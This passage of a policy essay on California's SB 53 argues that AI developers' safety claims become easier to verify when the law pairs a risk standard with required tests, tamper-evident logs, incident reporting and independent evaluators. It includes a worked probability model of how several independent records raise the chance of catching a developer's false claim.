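Even then, few experts know the field well and have no ties to developers. A large group of researchers wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement SB 53. By the time it came out in November, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Such moves do not show that anyone's judgement was biased, but a regulator may need rules on how soon evaluators can join a company they have assessed.

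### Records that make false claims easier to catch

The American sulphur dioxide programme combined a method requirement, chimney monitors, with an outcome standard, a limit on emissions. The monitors made it hard to lie about emissions, though they removed no pollution themselves.

SB 53 contains part of this combination. Its approach goes back to a working group set up by California's governor. The group's 2025 report recommended public transparency and third-party risk assessments, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Carnegie describes SB 53 as relying on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The law's main purpose is to produce evidence for later laws, which reduces the risk of locking in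 a bad rule too early.

The Carnegie report says California still has to strengthen the organisations that assess AI and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. The state will also have to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports. Verification under SB 53 is weak at present because the law requires no independent audit, and the law sets no limit on risk for the state to enforce.

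A fuller combination might work like this:

1. The law forbids a developer to release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.
2. The developer must run certain tests, with the model's safeguards on and off, and keep the results.
3. It must log what its models do and how it made its safety decisions, in a form that reveals later changes.
4. Evaluators whom the regulator appoints can read these records and run their own tests.
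5. The developer must report incidents, including those that happen during testing.
6. If required records are missing, the regulator assumes the worst about what they would have shown.

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives novices no useful help with biological weapons, knowing that this is false. With no other rules, the regulator has only that claim and whatever evidence the developer chose to provide. Under the combined rules, the claim also has to agree with the trial results, the model's logs, the notes of the release meeting, the incident reports and the evaluators' tests. The regulator can then catch the lie by showing that the developer's own records contradict it, without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

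If the regulator has an independent 10 percent chance of noticing a contradiction in each record, its chance of noticing at least one in *n* records is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Independent records | Chance of catching the false claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

The hypothetical developer in the earlier example does real safety work only if a false claim has more than a 25 percent chance of being caught, so three records would be enough to change its behaviour. But if one employee could alter all three, they would be little better than a single record at exposing a false claim.

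The developer could also falsify its records. Suppose this cut its chance of getting caught for the original claim to 5 percent, but the regulator discovered 30 percent of falsifications. The developer's total chance of getting caught would be 1 − (0.95 × 0.7), or about 34 percent, which is still enough to deter it. If the regulator discovered only 10 percent of falsifications, the total would fall to about 15 percent and the developer would lie. Secure logs are therefore as important as complete ones, and the penalty for altering them should be at least as high as the penalty for the claim they would have exposed.

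Good records also make honest developers less likely to be penalized by mistake, because they can show the regulator the results of their work. This strengthens the incentive to do the real work.

Developers could still comply with these rules on paper. A company could overwhelm the regulator with millions of pages, discuss its worst results only by phone, or avoid running any test that might create an embarrassing record. The risk that companies will avoid such tests is a good reason to require particular ones even after they stop reducing risk directly, because a developer that must test its model without safeguards cannot later say that it had no idea what the model could do.

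If a new law makes the regulator better at checking incident reports, developers may report more incidents because they can no longer hide them. A legislature that treated the increase as proof of failure could repeal a law that was working.

Nobody has tried the full combination on AI developers. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI got fuller records after spotting gaps, but they had no legal right to them, and a less cooperative company could have refused.

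Records are much less useful against a mistake that everyone shares. If the developer, its auditors and the regulator all wrongly believe that a filter blocks questions about dangerous viruses, the records will be consistent and no one will have lied. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case shared an assumption of this kind. More logs would not have corrected it, but someone whose job was to prove the aircraft unsafe might have.
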